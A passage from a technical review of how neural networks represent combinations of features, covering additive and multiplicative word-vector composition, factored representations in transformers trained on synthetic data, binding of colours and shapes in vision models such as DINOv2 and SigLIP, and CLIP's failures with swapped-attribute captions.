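- Subsective: the phrase covers some of the things that the noun covers. A small elephant is an elephant, but it isn't a small animal.
- Privative: the phrase covers things outside the noun. A fake apple isn't an apple.

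These classes don't fully determine which code a network uses. "Small" isn't intersective, but a network can still represent it additively. If one direction encodes absolute size, "small" can subtract a fixed amount from the typical size of each kind of animal. A small elephant then still has a much higher value along that direction than a large mouse, so no single threshold separates the small animals from the rest.

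"Fake" is harder because its effect depends on the noun. A fake apple looks like an apple but doesn't taste like one, while a fake smile is a real facial movement without the feeling. *Language, logic and ontology* observes that each adjective-noun pair seems to need its own rule, which led some authors, such as Lahav (1989), to argue against compositionality. If they are right, a code for such phrases would need a large remainder. According to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), most computational work on adjectives and nouns doesn't discuss privative adjectives such as "fake", so the results of that work apply mainly to the easier cases.

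### Adding and multiplying word vectors

Researchers were testing rules for combining word vectors long before transformers. Mitchell and Lapata (2008) compared several ways to predict the vector of a phrase from the vectors u and v of its words, including:

- addition: u + v
- weighted addition: αu + βv
- multiplication of matching coordinates: u ⊙ v

The last rule is much cruder than a tensor product because it multiplies each coordinate of u by only one coordinate of v. All three rules also use a fixed vector for each word.

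Baroni and Zamparelli (2010) instead treated an adjective as a function that turns a noun's vector into a phrase's vector. In their model, "red" is a matrix A(red), and the vector for "red apple" is A(red)·v(apple). Changing "green" to "red" adds (A(red) − A(green))·v(apple) to the phrase's vector for an apple and (A(red) − A(green))·v(hair) for hair. The change depends on the noun, so the code isn't additive. But the same matrix applies to every noun, so the model can give apples and hair different reds without storing either combination. Each adjective takes many more numbers than in an additive code, 90,000 if the vectors have 300 coordinates.

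Addition works well for modern embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested six rules for predicting the vector of a compound word, such as "bookstore", from the vectors of its parts, using 8,956 compounds. For models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.77 for addition and 0.87 for ridge regression, a fitted linear rule. Multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate gave a cosine of about zero.

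That failure isn't evidence against multiplicative codes in general. Embedding coordinates can be negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so multiplying matching coordinates loses sign information that addition preserves. A tensor product keeps all the pairwise products, and a later linear step can select the useful ones.

High cosines can be misleading too. Addition reached a cosine of 0.89 for BERT, the highest of any model, but random pairs of compounds also had very similar vectors. Relative to that baseline, BERT did far worse than the other models.

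Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", and addition predicted their vectors as accurately as it predicted those of existing words. This is good evidence that the models don't store a separate vector for each compound. The researchers also conclude that the additive structure comes from the models' architecture and not from their training, but this doesn't follow, because the models were trained on an enormous amount of text, even though it didn't include "zoodough". Testing the claim would require an untrained network.

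Their test closest to the "red apple" case paired each of 25 adjectives with each of 25 nouns, producing phrases such as "metal papaya" and "magenta watermelon". For the Google and Mistral models, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was, so the additive part is large. Cosine similarity can't show whether the small difference is noise, a shift in meaning or something specific to the combination.

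Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested held-out combinations using 2,458 sentences from an existing dataset, whose labels list the concepts in each sentence, such as "location" and "genre". They left out each of the 90 combinations of concepts in turn, fitted a vector for each concept using the remaining combinations, and checked whether the sum of the missing combination's concept vectors matched its average vector. Additivity increased during training. It also increased from layer to layer but fell at the top, so a researcher who probes only the last layer could underestimate how additive a model is. Guo and colleagues point to phrases such as "hot dog" as cases that no sum of the parts can get right.

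### Can language models draw the right inferences?

A model might have an orderly vector for "small elephant" and still make incorrect inferences from the phrase. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared vectors for such phrases with the inferences models made, using four families of language models. One task tested whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. For example, a runner who sets a new record has set a record, but police who arrest an alleged thief may not have arrested a thief. Another task included inferences from "red car" to "red vehicle", which is valid, and from "small elephant" to "small animal", which isn't.

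The models' answers varied widely. On the first task, instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) lowered one LLaMA-2 model's weighted F1 score from 78 to 18. But linear probes for the correct answer stayed above chance at every layer tested in every model. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure, even though their answers don't reliably reflect it.

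Correlation could explain the probe results, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. "Alleged" usually blocks the inference and "new" usually doesn't, so a probe can beat chance from the adjective alone. A stricter test would use adjectives whose effect depends on the noun, and hold out some of the pairs from the probe's training data. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) tested language models' judgements about new pairs of this kind. The models generalised to these pairs, but their answers didn't match the full range of human answers. One model rated a "counterfeit attack" as definitely an attack, apparently because it treated the phrase as a compound of two nouns.

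### Phrases in the brain

Researchers can record people's brain activity while they describe the same picture in different ways. In *The neural representation of concepts during composition*, Fyshe, Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen showed people five kinds of object in five colours, on coloured backgrounds, and used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. For a white lamp on a green background, people said "lamp" in one condition and "white lamp" in another. In a third, they named the background colour and then the object, so they said "green lamp" as a list of two things.

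The adjective was harder to decode when it described the object than when it was an item in a list. The noun was easier to decode in the phrase, though only later in the trial. A decoder trained on people saying "lamp" alone also worked well on the phrases (up to 73% accuracy, where chance is 50%) and less well on the lists. The object's representation seems to stay mostly the same in the phrase, while the colour's seems to change. In a purely additive code, neither should depend on whether the words form a phrase. But the early difference in the adjective could have arisen because people had to attend to the background in one condition and to the object in the other.

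Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues (2025) compared possible rules for combining words more directly in *Compositionality in the semantic network*, using fMRI data from 85 people in four earlier studies of two-word combinations. They predicted a vector for each combination by adding the word vectors, by multiplying matching coordinates, or by transforming each word's vector according to its position before adding. Only the last rule gives "house dog" and "dog house" different vectors. They then checked whether combinations with similar predicted vectors also produced similar brain activity.

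In BA45, a part of the left frontal lobe involved in language, Ciapparelli and colleagues found compositional representations that fitted multiplication best. They interpret this as an intersection of the two words' features. Multiplication fails for embedding models, but the two results don't conflict, because Nagar and colleagues predicted the vectors themselves, while Ciapparelli and colleagues only compared patterns of similarity.

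### When training favours separate parts

All of this describes trained networks. Whether training should produce an additive code at all depends partly on the data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using artificial data whose hidden structure they knew exactly.

Their starting point is that a network that predicts the next token needs to keep track of whatever produces the tokens. Suppose the source contains two hidden switches. The tokens so far imply that the first is on with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6, independently of each other. The network could represent this in two ways:

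- A joint representation has a probability for each combination: 0.48 for both on, 0.32 for only the first, 0.12 for only the second and 0.08 for neither. These are the products of the separate probabilities, so this is a tensor product.
- A factored representation has only the 0.8 and the 0.6, each in its own subspace at right angles to the other. This is an additive code.

Here the factored version loses nothing, because multiplying its two numbers recovers the four joint probabilities. But suppose the tokens imply that the switches are always in the same position, with both positions equally likely. The joint probabilities are then 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The factored version has 0.5 for each switch, the same as if nothing were known about either.

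The data in the experiments came from five hidden processes, or factors, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At each step, three of them emitted one of three symbols, and two emitted one of four. Together, the five symbols from each step formed a single token, so there were 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The network received only the token's number, such as 347, with no indication that it stood for five symbols.

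A joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. Linear probes recovered the state of all five factors from the trained transformer, but this can't show which representation the transformer uses. Each factor's probabilities are sums of joint probabilities, so a linear probe can read them from either one.

Shai and colleagues therefore counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the representations. The number was about 100 before training, then fell steeply and settled at 11, close to the 10 of a factored code and far below the 135 that a joint code would need by the same measure. The main network had only 120 coordinates per token, too few for the full joint code, but networks with 480 behaved the same way.

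Varying one factor while keeping the other four fixed revealed that factor's subspace. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they were nearly separate. The separation was already there in the vectors the network assigned to the tokens, before any attention or nonlinear layer. Each of the 432 arbitrary tokens stood for a combination of five symbols, and the network had learned to represent them that way.

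In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the symbols emitted by those before it. This made the factors correlated, but a factored code still loses nothing if the tokens reveal everything that passes between the factors. The network again used about 10 dimensions, so correlation between attributes doesn't by itself force a network to store combinations.

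### Factoring when it costs accuracy

In the third experiment, a random token replaced the real one with probability ε, which made a factored code lose information. The network couldn't identify which tokens were random, and a random token is uninformative about all five factors at once. What a token implies about one factor therefore depends on whether it also fits the others, and only a joint representation can capture this dependence.

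Shai and colleagues tried values of ε from 0 to 0.5. In every case, the representation shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It mostly stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it slowly gained dimensions as training went on, and the predictions improved. Even at the highest noise level, the final distribution of variance looked more like a factored code than a joint one.

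The Factored World Hypothesis is the general claim that transformers have a built-in tendency towards factored representations, even when a larger representation would be more faithful to the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, showed the same tendency less sharply.

The early collapse might have a simpler cause than a preference for factored codes. Gradient descent tends to learn first whatever reduces the error most, and the separate factors probably matter more for prediction than the correlations between them. A network without that preference could still learn a factored code first and a joint code later. Counting components can also miss small interactions, as a high R² can, so the networks with 11 dimensions could still contain some that a linear probe can read.

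In a follow-up, *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of simulated agents that respond to one another. The networks again represented each agent in a separate subspace. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions was within one of what a factored code needs, whereas a joint code would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many. But when Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's actions from the training data, the ideal representation grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the networks' representations also grew. Whether the parts of a system can be represented separately thus depends on how much of the system is included in the training data.

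### From artificial data to large models

Experiments on images suggest that networks don't automatically factor combinations into separate attributes. Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained vision networks from scratch on different numbers of combinations. Networks trained on few combinations relied on spurious features. Those trained on more learned features that distinguished the attribute values but didn't combine additively. The code became additive only when the networks saw a wide variety of combinations, and extra pictures of the same combinations didn't help.

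These results fit those of Shai and colleagues, whose independent factors produce nearly fully crossed data. Uselis and colleagues prove that when a network has an additive code, two combinations per attribute value can be enough for it to generalise perfectly to new combinations. But the results here also suggest that a network needs to see many more combinations than that before it learns an additive code.

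Researchers know the factors behind artificial data, so they can work out in advance that the answer should be 10 dimensions or 242. They can't do this for a model trained on the web, because nobody has a list of the factors behind ordinary text. The experiments show that next-token prediction alone can produce a factored code, even where that code loses information, but they can't show how much of a large model's representation is factored.

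Shai and colleagues expect large models to factor too, since the number of possible combinations in the world vastly exceeds the number of coordinates in any network. This is a strong argument against storing every combination, but a weak one against storing a few thousand useful ones. "Red wine" is common enough, and different enough from other red things, to be worth storing. If large models behave like the small ones in the noise experiment, the representation of "red wine" should start as the sum of those for "red" and "wine" and develop a remainder later in training. Researchers could check this by comparing the remainders of common and rare phrases in copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

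## Scenes with several objects and the binding problem

A sum of attribute vectors can completely describe a single red square. When a scene contains a second object, the same kind of sum may no longer show which colour goes with which shape. A network that keeps track of these pairings has solved the binding problem.

### The swap argument

In any additive code, including the toy code, a scene with a red apple and a green pear has the same total as one with a green apple and a red pear, because both totals contain the same four attribute vectors. Every probe therefore gives both scenes the same answer, which is wrong for one of them, so its accuracy on a balanced set of swapped scenes is 50%. This limit is stricter than the 75% limit for XOR with a single object, which applies only to linear probes.

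A probe that reliably tells swapped scenes apart thus proves that the representation contains more than the attributes, but not that the network has a vector for "red square". The network may keep the objects in separate tokens, each of which could be just the sum of its attribute vectors. Even a single vector can distinguish the scenes if, say, the larger object contributes twice as much as the smaller one. If the red square is the larger object, "red" and "square" are both strong, and this shared strength acts as a binding signal.

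In scenes with more objects, a fair swap must also preserve the number of objects of each colour and each shape. In an additive code, each red object adds another u(red), so the code can record how many red objects there are. Even if the code has no binding, a probe could use these counts to guess that a red square is more likely in a scene with five red objects and five squares than in a scene with one of each.

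### Where the problem comes from

In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg takes his main example from Frank Rosenblatt, who worked on early neural networks around 1960. A network has four units, which respond to a triangle, a square, anything in the upper half of the picture and anything in the lower half. An output unit is supposed to detect a square in the upper half, so it responds when "square" and "upper" are both active. But a triangle above a square activates all four units, so the output unit responds even though the square is in the lower half. Von der Malsburg calls this merging of several objects' features the "superposition catastrophe".

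In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that brain theories of the time had no way to express that two active cells represent parts of the same object. Giving each combination its own cell would take too many neurons. He proposed that the brain instead uses timing, so that cells firing in synchrony, within a fraction of a second, belong together. But the groups have to take turns, so the brain can express only a few of them in the time of a quick reaction. His later review suggests that the brain uses synchrony in new situations and gradually builds dedicated circuits for the groupings that prove useful.

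The psychologists Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that people register colours and shapes automatically across the whole visual field, but have to attend to one object at a time to combine them correctly. In one experiment, six people searched for a target among up to 30 letters, mostly brown Ts and green Xs. When the target was a green T, search times fitted a letter-by-letter scan that took about 60 milliseconds per letter and stopped at the target. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds to a successful search.

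The theory also predicts that people who can't attend to each object will sometimes combine features wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) called these errors illusory conjunctions, and gave the example of seeing a green rose in a red vase. In one of their experiments, people saw three coloured letters between two black digits, and had to report the digits before the letters. They often gave one letter's colour to another. *Demystifying visual awareness* instead attributes the errors to the double task being too complex. It also points out that the experimenters adjusted the display time to set the difficulty, and that people make no such errors if the digit task is easy enough.

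Some vision scientists deny that the brain has a binding problem, partly because many neurons respond to several features jointly. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* replies that people sometimes see colours paired with the wrong movements. The question is easier to settle for artificial networks, because researchers can record every coordinate and know which objects are in the picture.

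### Measuring binding in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn the question into one about quantities of information. They describe each scene by two lists of ones and zeros:

- The feature code F has an entry for every attribute value, such as "red" or "square". The entry is 1 if any object in the scene has that value.
- The object code O has an entry for every possible combination, such as "red square". The entry is 1 if the scene contains such an object.

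O determines F, because a scene with a red square must contain something red, but F doesn't determine O, because the two swapped scenes have the same F.

The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O before anyone looks at the representation. If N object codes are equally likely, it is log₂ N bits. H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains when the representation Z is known. Huang and colleagues define binding information as the difference:

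I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

This includes information about single attributes, because learning that nothing in the scene is red rules out every red object. To remove that part, they condition on F. Since O determines F, the result is a simple subtraction:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

For example, suppose the two swapped scenes are equally common and no others occur. Then F is always the same, so H(F) is 0, while O has two possible values, so H(O) is 1 bit. A plain sum of attribute vectors has 0 bits of binding information, and any representation that distinguishes the scenes has 1 bit.

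Nobody can compute H(O|Z) directly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with probes. If a probe outputs probabilities, its average cross-entropy loss in bits can't be lower than H(O|Z). Subtracting the loss from H(O) therefore gives a lower bound on I(O;Z), apart from sampling error, and better probes give tighter bounds. The conditional version isn't strictly a lower bound, because it subtracts an estimate of I(F;Z) that may be too low.

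O has far too many possible values for a single classifier, so they train one probe per combination. Each probe receives the representation plus the correct answers for the combinations earlier in the list, and the losses add up to an estimate for the whole code. Without the earlier answers, the loss of one type of probe rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

### Eighteen objects in one vector

The main dataset, ColorShape, has eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each picture, Huang and colleagues choose six colours and six shapes at random. They then choose 18 of the 36 possible combinations, so that every chosen colour and shape appears, and place the objects at random without overlap.

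There are 784 ways to choose the colours and shapes, of which 131 are reserved for the test set, so H(F) = log₂ 131 ≈ 7.0 bits. Each choice allows about 8.06 billion sets of 18 objects, which adds 32.9 bits and brings H(O) to 39.9 bits. The 32.9 bits are the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which colours and shapes are present but not how they combine.

Huang and colleagues first probed the summary token of DINOv2-Large with linear probes, quadratic probes (which can multiply pairs of coordinates) and deep probes with four layers of 1,024 units. They then gave all the patch tokens from the last layer to an attention probe. For each possible object, this probe learns which tokens to look for, averages the tokens with the highest weights on the best matches, and applies a quadratic readout to the average.

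| Probe | Input | Binding information (bits) | Beyond attributes (bits) | Share of the 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Deep | Summary token | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| Attention | All patch tokens | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

If the deep probe comes close to the best possible readout, the patch tokens contain nearly all the information and the summary token contains less than half of it. When the object in question was in the picture, the attention probe almost always gave the highest weight to a patch that showed it.

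The 0.3 bits for the linear probe overstate the contrast. For all three probes on the summary token, Huang and colleagues subtract the 5.4 bits that a quadratic probe finds about F. Linear probes find only 2.6 bits about F, and subtracting those instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9% of the total. So the linear probes have trouble with the attributes as well as the combinations.

### Why a quadratic probe finds more than a linear one

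Even 3.1 bits is far less than 12.5. Most of the information that the quadratic probe finds is in the summary token but not in a form that a linear readout can use, and this narrows down the possible codes. Three ways of storing a scene in one vector give different results on swapped scenes:

| Code for the scene | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of attribute vectors | Fails | Fails |
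| Sum of one dedicated vector per object | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Attribute vectors multiplied by object labels that vary from scene to scene | Fails | Succeeds |

A sum of tensor products of colour and shape behaves like the dedicated code if the attribute vectors are linearly independent. The summary token of DINOv2-Large has 1,024 coordinates, more than enough for 64 separate directions, and linear probes would have found such directions easily. The probes' poor results are therefore good evidence that the network doesn't store each combination along its own direction, at least not in this token.

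The unequal contributions mentioned earlier are a simple case of the third code. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 for red and −1 for blue, the second is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and one object, chosen at random, counts double. A red square and a blue circle then add up to (1, 1) if the square counts double and (−1, −1) if the circle does. A red circle and a blue square add up to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). This is the XOR pattern, so a quadratic probe can distinguish the two scenes but a linear one can't.

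Huang and colleagues looked into the structure further by making the quadratic probes share weights. The probe for "red square" uses the same matrix U(red) as the probe for "red circle", and the same V(square) as the one for "blue square". Its score is

(U(red)·h) · (V(square)·h) + b

where h is the representation together with the earlier answers. These probes have a sixth of the parameters, and their loss is only 2.4 bits higher. That leaves about 10 of the 12.5 bits, so most of the information is available to a single rule that treats all combinations alike. Huang and colleagues call this a conjunctive encoding of objects. It also fits a code with object labels, in which U(red) would pick out the labels of everything red, V(square) those of every square, and the product would be large when the two sets have a label in common. In that case the summary token contains matching labels, and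 the probe does the multiplying.

### Is the probe doing the combining?

A quadratic or deep probe can compute combinations itself, so its success on a single object provides nearly no evidence of an interaction remainder. This objection is weaker with several objects because of the swap argument. Whatever the probe computes, the representation must contain information about which colour goes with which shape for the probe to succeed.

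The probes haven't just memorised scenes. The test pictures use sets of colours and shapes that never occur together in the training pictures, and there are so many object codes that practically every scene is new. Yet the quadratic probe's loss was only 0.6 bits higher on the test set than on the training set. But each of the 64 combinations, such as red square, can still appear in training, so a probe could learn each one separately. It would be more demanding to train the weight-sharing probes without any red squares and then test them on red squares.

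Counting is a more serious problem. F records whether a colour is present but not how many objects have it, which varies from one to six in these pictures. An additive code could represent these numbers without binding anything. Exact counts for all the colours and shapes would reduce the uncertainty about O by roughly 20 bits beyond F, more than the 13.9 bits the deep probe finds in the summary token. Counts could also explain why the weight-sharing probe does well, since the chance that a scene contains a red square is roughly proportional to the number of red objects times the number of squares.

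The linear probes provide some evidence against this explanation. If the summary token stored accurate counts linearly, a linear probe could subtract the red objects among the earlier answers from the total to get the number still to come, and it should have recovered much more than 5.7 bits. But the token might store the counts nonlinearly. Counts can't fully explain the result for the patch tokens, because 31.0 bits is well above 20.

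A high score also doesn't mean that the network has computed anything. Huang and colleagues prove that binding information can't increase from one layer to the next, and the pixels already contain all of it. The patch tokens show that DINOv2 preserves this information in a form a fairly simple probe can read. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of this is due to training.

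### Hidden objects and photographs

Huang and colleagues also tested how binding information changes when objects hide one another. They rendered three-dimensional scenes from five camera heights, because a low camera makes the objects overlap more. For this test they joined the summary token to the average of the patch tokens. The share of binding information they could decode beyond attributes rose steadily from 45.0% with the lowest camera to 58.7% with the highest.

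Overlap may not be the only cause, since changing the camera angle also changes how large each object looks. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) finds that a simpler signal of whether two patches belong to the same object doesn't depend on occlusion once object size is controlled for. Both results may be right, because a mostly hidden object can be hard to identify even if the network groups its visible patches correctly.

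For photographs, Huang and colleagues used Visual Genome, in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. They paired the 20 most frequent objects with 20 colours or with 20 other common attributes. DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP scored 40% to 47%, compared with 42% to 56% on a version of ColorShape with seven colours and seven shapes. The models thus seem to bind attributes to objects in natural images too. The percentages for photographs are less certain, though, because the researchers had to estimate H(O|F) by assuming that objects occur independently. In real photographs, green grass and blue sky tend to appear together, so the true value of H(O|F) is probably lower, and the scores may be too high.

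### Swapping attributes while keeping the counts

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) uses a version of the swap test that rules out counting. Each picture contains one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target is a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe has to identify both its colour and shape. Some of the other objects share the target's colour and others share its shape, but only the target combines one of these colours with one of these shapes.

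The test swaps the target's colour or shape with that of another object. This changes the correct answer but not the number of objects of each colour and shape. A probe gets credit only if it is right about both the original picture and the swapped one, so random guessing among six answers scores 1/36, or 2.8%.

They kept the vision model SigLIP frozen and compared four ways of reading its 729 patch tokens or its summary vector:

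| Vector that the probe receives | Small MLP probe (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Average of all patch tokens | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Foveated: weighted average, with weights learned from the task | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| Average of the patches that show the target | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The foveated readout is named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. Without being given the target's location, it learns a single query vector, compares it with every patch token, and gives the best matches the most weight.

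The failure of the first two readouts is not apparent from their accuracy on unswapped pictures. On these, the MLP probe on the average of all patches was right 66% of the time with 10 to 19 other objects and 45% with 40 or more, well above the 17% expected by chance. It seems to have relied on counts. Its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points when the number of other objects with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell by 25 points when the number with the alternative target shape increased from one to three. The foveated readout's accuracy barely changed in either case.

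Since a linear probe does as well as an MLP once the right patches are selected, the patch tokens need only an additive code. The query can add up the evidence for a target colour and a target shape, and only the target scores highly on both. A linear probe can then read the target's colour and shape from the weighted average. The network solves the binding problem here by keeping objects in different places, without a direction for "red triangle".

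Summary vectors may still contain some binding information, because the target is tiny and a change to it nearly disappears in an average over 729 patches. In a second task, all the objects were black and the probe only had to detect whether the picture contained a circle or a triangle. The summary and average readouts scored 54% and 59%, where chance is 25%, and the foveated one scored 94%. The summary and average readouts therefore miss small objects even when there are no colours to bind. On the colour task, CLIP's summary vector scored 8.7%, slightly better than SigLIP's. Testing Huang and colleagues' probes on pairs of scenes with equal counts would show how much of their 13.9 bits is about binding.

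Michalkiewicz and colleagues also used photographs of two objects of the same kind in different colours, such as a brown animal above a white one, and tested whether a readout could answer a question about each object. With the summary vector or the average, the readout answered both questions correctly about 4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a probe given only the questions. Accuracy rose to 17% when the question determined which patches to select. Even averaging the patches inside the correct box gave only 33%, partly because the colour labels are noisy.

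### When models give an object its neighbour's colour

All these probes measure what someone could read from a representation. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still mix up objects. Huang and colleagues cite a model that described one cell of a grid puzzle as a triangle with an X inside, although the triangle and the X were in neighbouring cells. (CLIP's trouble with matching images to captions is a separate matter, because it also depends on the text vectors.)

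*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors with 524 images of three to six similar objects in a row and 9,580 questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" It counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the row. The commercial models Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus misbound on 5.8% and 9.3% of the questions, and five open models on 14% to 34%. About 80% of the misbinding answers matched an object right next to the one the question asked about.

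Xu, Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete within the model. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the rows have only three objects, so a model that picked one of the other objects at random would choose a direct neighbour about 60% of the time. Some questions also mention a neighbour, as in "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", so a model that just repeats "red" is counted as making a neighbour error. A model that had bound every colour correctly would make the same kind of error if it miscounted and looked at the second car instead of the third.

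Cropping the image to the object in question helped some models a lot. On the questions used for this test, misbinding fell from 34% to 15% for LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model, but rose from 7.2% to 9.0% for Gemini, even though cropping had removed most of the competing objects. Some answers counted as misbinding must therefore be ordinary colour mistakes that happen to match a neighbour. Asking the models to list all the objects and their colours before answering had mixed results. InternVL3's misbinding fell from 14.0% to 9.7%, but LLaVA-1.5 lost 23 points of accuracy.

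Training may work better than prompting. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, fine-tuned vision-language models to refer to objects one at a time by their coordinates. This eliminated binding errors on their tasks and helped the models handle new combinations. The method closely resembles Treisman and Gelade's account of human vision, in which people attend to one object at a time.

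## How CLIP-type embeddings store objects

CLIP compares a whole picture with a whole caption using two vectors, one from each encoder. Given a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, it often scores "a yellow cube and a red sphere" as highly as the correct caption. Yet a linear probe on the picture's vector can usually identify which object is red.

### Captions with the colours swapped

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on computer-rendered pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with five descriptions to choose from for each picture. CLIP chose correctly 92–98% of the time when the picture contained one object. With two objects, accuracy fell to between 7% and 31%, depending on the set of pictures, compared with 20% for random guessing. Two of the wrong descriptions mixed up the objects, so a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere came with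 "red sphere" and "yellow cube" as well as the correct "red cube". A model that represents only which colours and shapes are present can't distinguish between these three descriptions and should be right about a third of the time. CLIP's wrong answers nearly always had either the right colour or the right shape. The paper describes CLIP's image vectors as a "bag of concepts".

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP could match a photograph to the correct caption in pairs such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same score, 61.6%, for a large CLIP model on this test.

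CLIP's training may explain this. It rewards the model for picking a picture's caption out of a batch, and the other captions usually describe quite different things, so a list of what is in the picture is enough. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions, or cut the pictures into nine pieces and rearranged them, most models still matched pictures with captions nearly as well. They conclude that this kind of training does little to make models learn which attribute belongs to which object.

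### Reading one encoder at a time

A model can fail to match pictures with captions because its vectors lack the information, or because the two encoders store it differently. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested which explanation applies to CLIP. When CLIP chose between the correct caption and one with swapped colours, it was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three synthetic datasets. They then trained linear probes on one encoder at a time, with a separate probe for each kind of object, so that one probe predicted the cube's colour, for instance. On new scenes, accuracy was 95–99% for image vectors and 99–100% for text vectors.

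Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. A more suitable baseline is a probe that uses the two colours in the scene but has to guess which object has which. In their scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, it would be right 56% of the time rather than 50%, because the two objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight. The scores of 96% for images and 100% for text are far above this, so each encoder's vectors record which colour goes with which object.

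Koishigarina and colleagues also trained two networks from scratch to list the colours in a scene without assigning them to objects. Probes for the colour of a particular object reached 66% on the image network and 85% on the text network. Both scores are well below CLIP's, which the researchers take as evidence that a bag-of-words model lacks the necessary structure. But both are above 56%, so the networks still encode some binding even though their training task didn't require it.

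The image probes' accuracy falls from about 90% in scenes with two objects to about 60% with ten, while accuracy for text stays above 80%. In another test, a probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. This is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because exact counts of red objects and cubes would be enough to detect the sphere. Adding it makes the number of red objects one larger than the number of cubes.

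### A linear map between the encoders

If both encoders store the pairings but in different directions, a linear map might translate between them. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix A that transforms the text vector before the comparison:

score = (image vector) · A(text vector)

The encoders stayed frozen, and the training data included captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. On test scenes, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% for the cubes, spheres and cylinders, and from 50% to 94% for coloured animals. On the photographs of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a smaller CLIP model improved only from 63% to 69%. When the map was trained on captions of everyday scenes, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell from 56% to 46%.

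The test scenes were new combinations of objects that had already appeared in training. For example, "brown cube and blue sphere" might be in the training data and "brown cube and red cylinder" in the test data. When Koishigarina and colleagues used the original split from Lewis and colleagues, which keeps brown cubes out of the training data altogether, accuracy fell to 1.29%. Fine-tuning all of CLIP had given 0.25%. Both are far below chance, presumably because the models gave higher scores to wrong descriptions that had appeared in training. The map therefore works like a dictionary with an entry for each coloured object, and can translate "brown cube" only if brown cubes were in its training data.

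Matching parts of the picture with parts of the caption is another way to improve CLIP without retraining it. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) cuts the picture into smaller crops and the caption into phrases, finds the crops that best fit each phrase and combines the scores. If a crop shows only one object, its vector doesn't need to record which colour belongs to which object. Song and colleagues match individual words with image patches, which raised accuracy on swapped attributes in photographs from 61.6% to 63.5%. But when they kept the weight of each word and patch and shuffled the pairings, accuracy rose by another 0.9 points. The small gain on attributes therefore doesn't seem to come from matching words with the right patches.

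### Scenes as sums of object vectors

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined how a single vector stores the pairings. They propose that a scene's vector is roughly a sum of object vectors, one for each combination such as "red cube":

h(red cube, yellow sphere) ≈ u(red cube) + u(yellow sphere)

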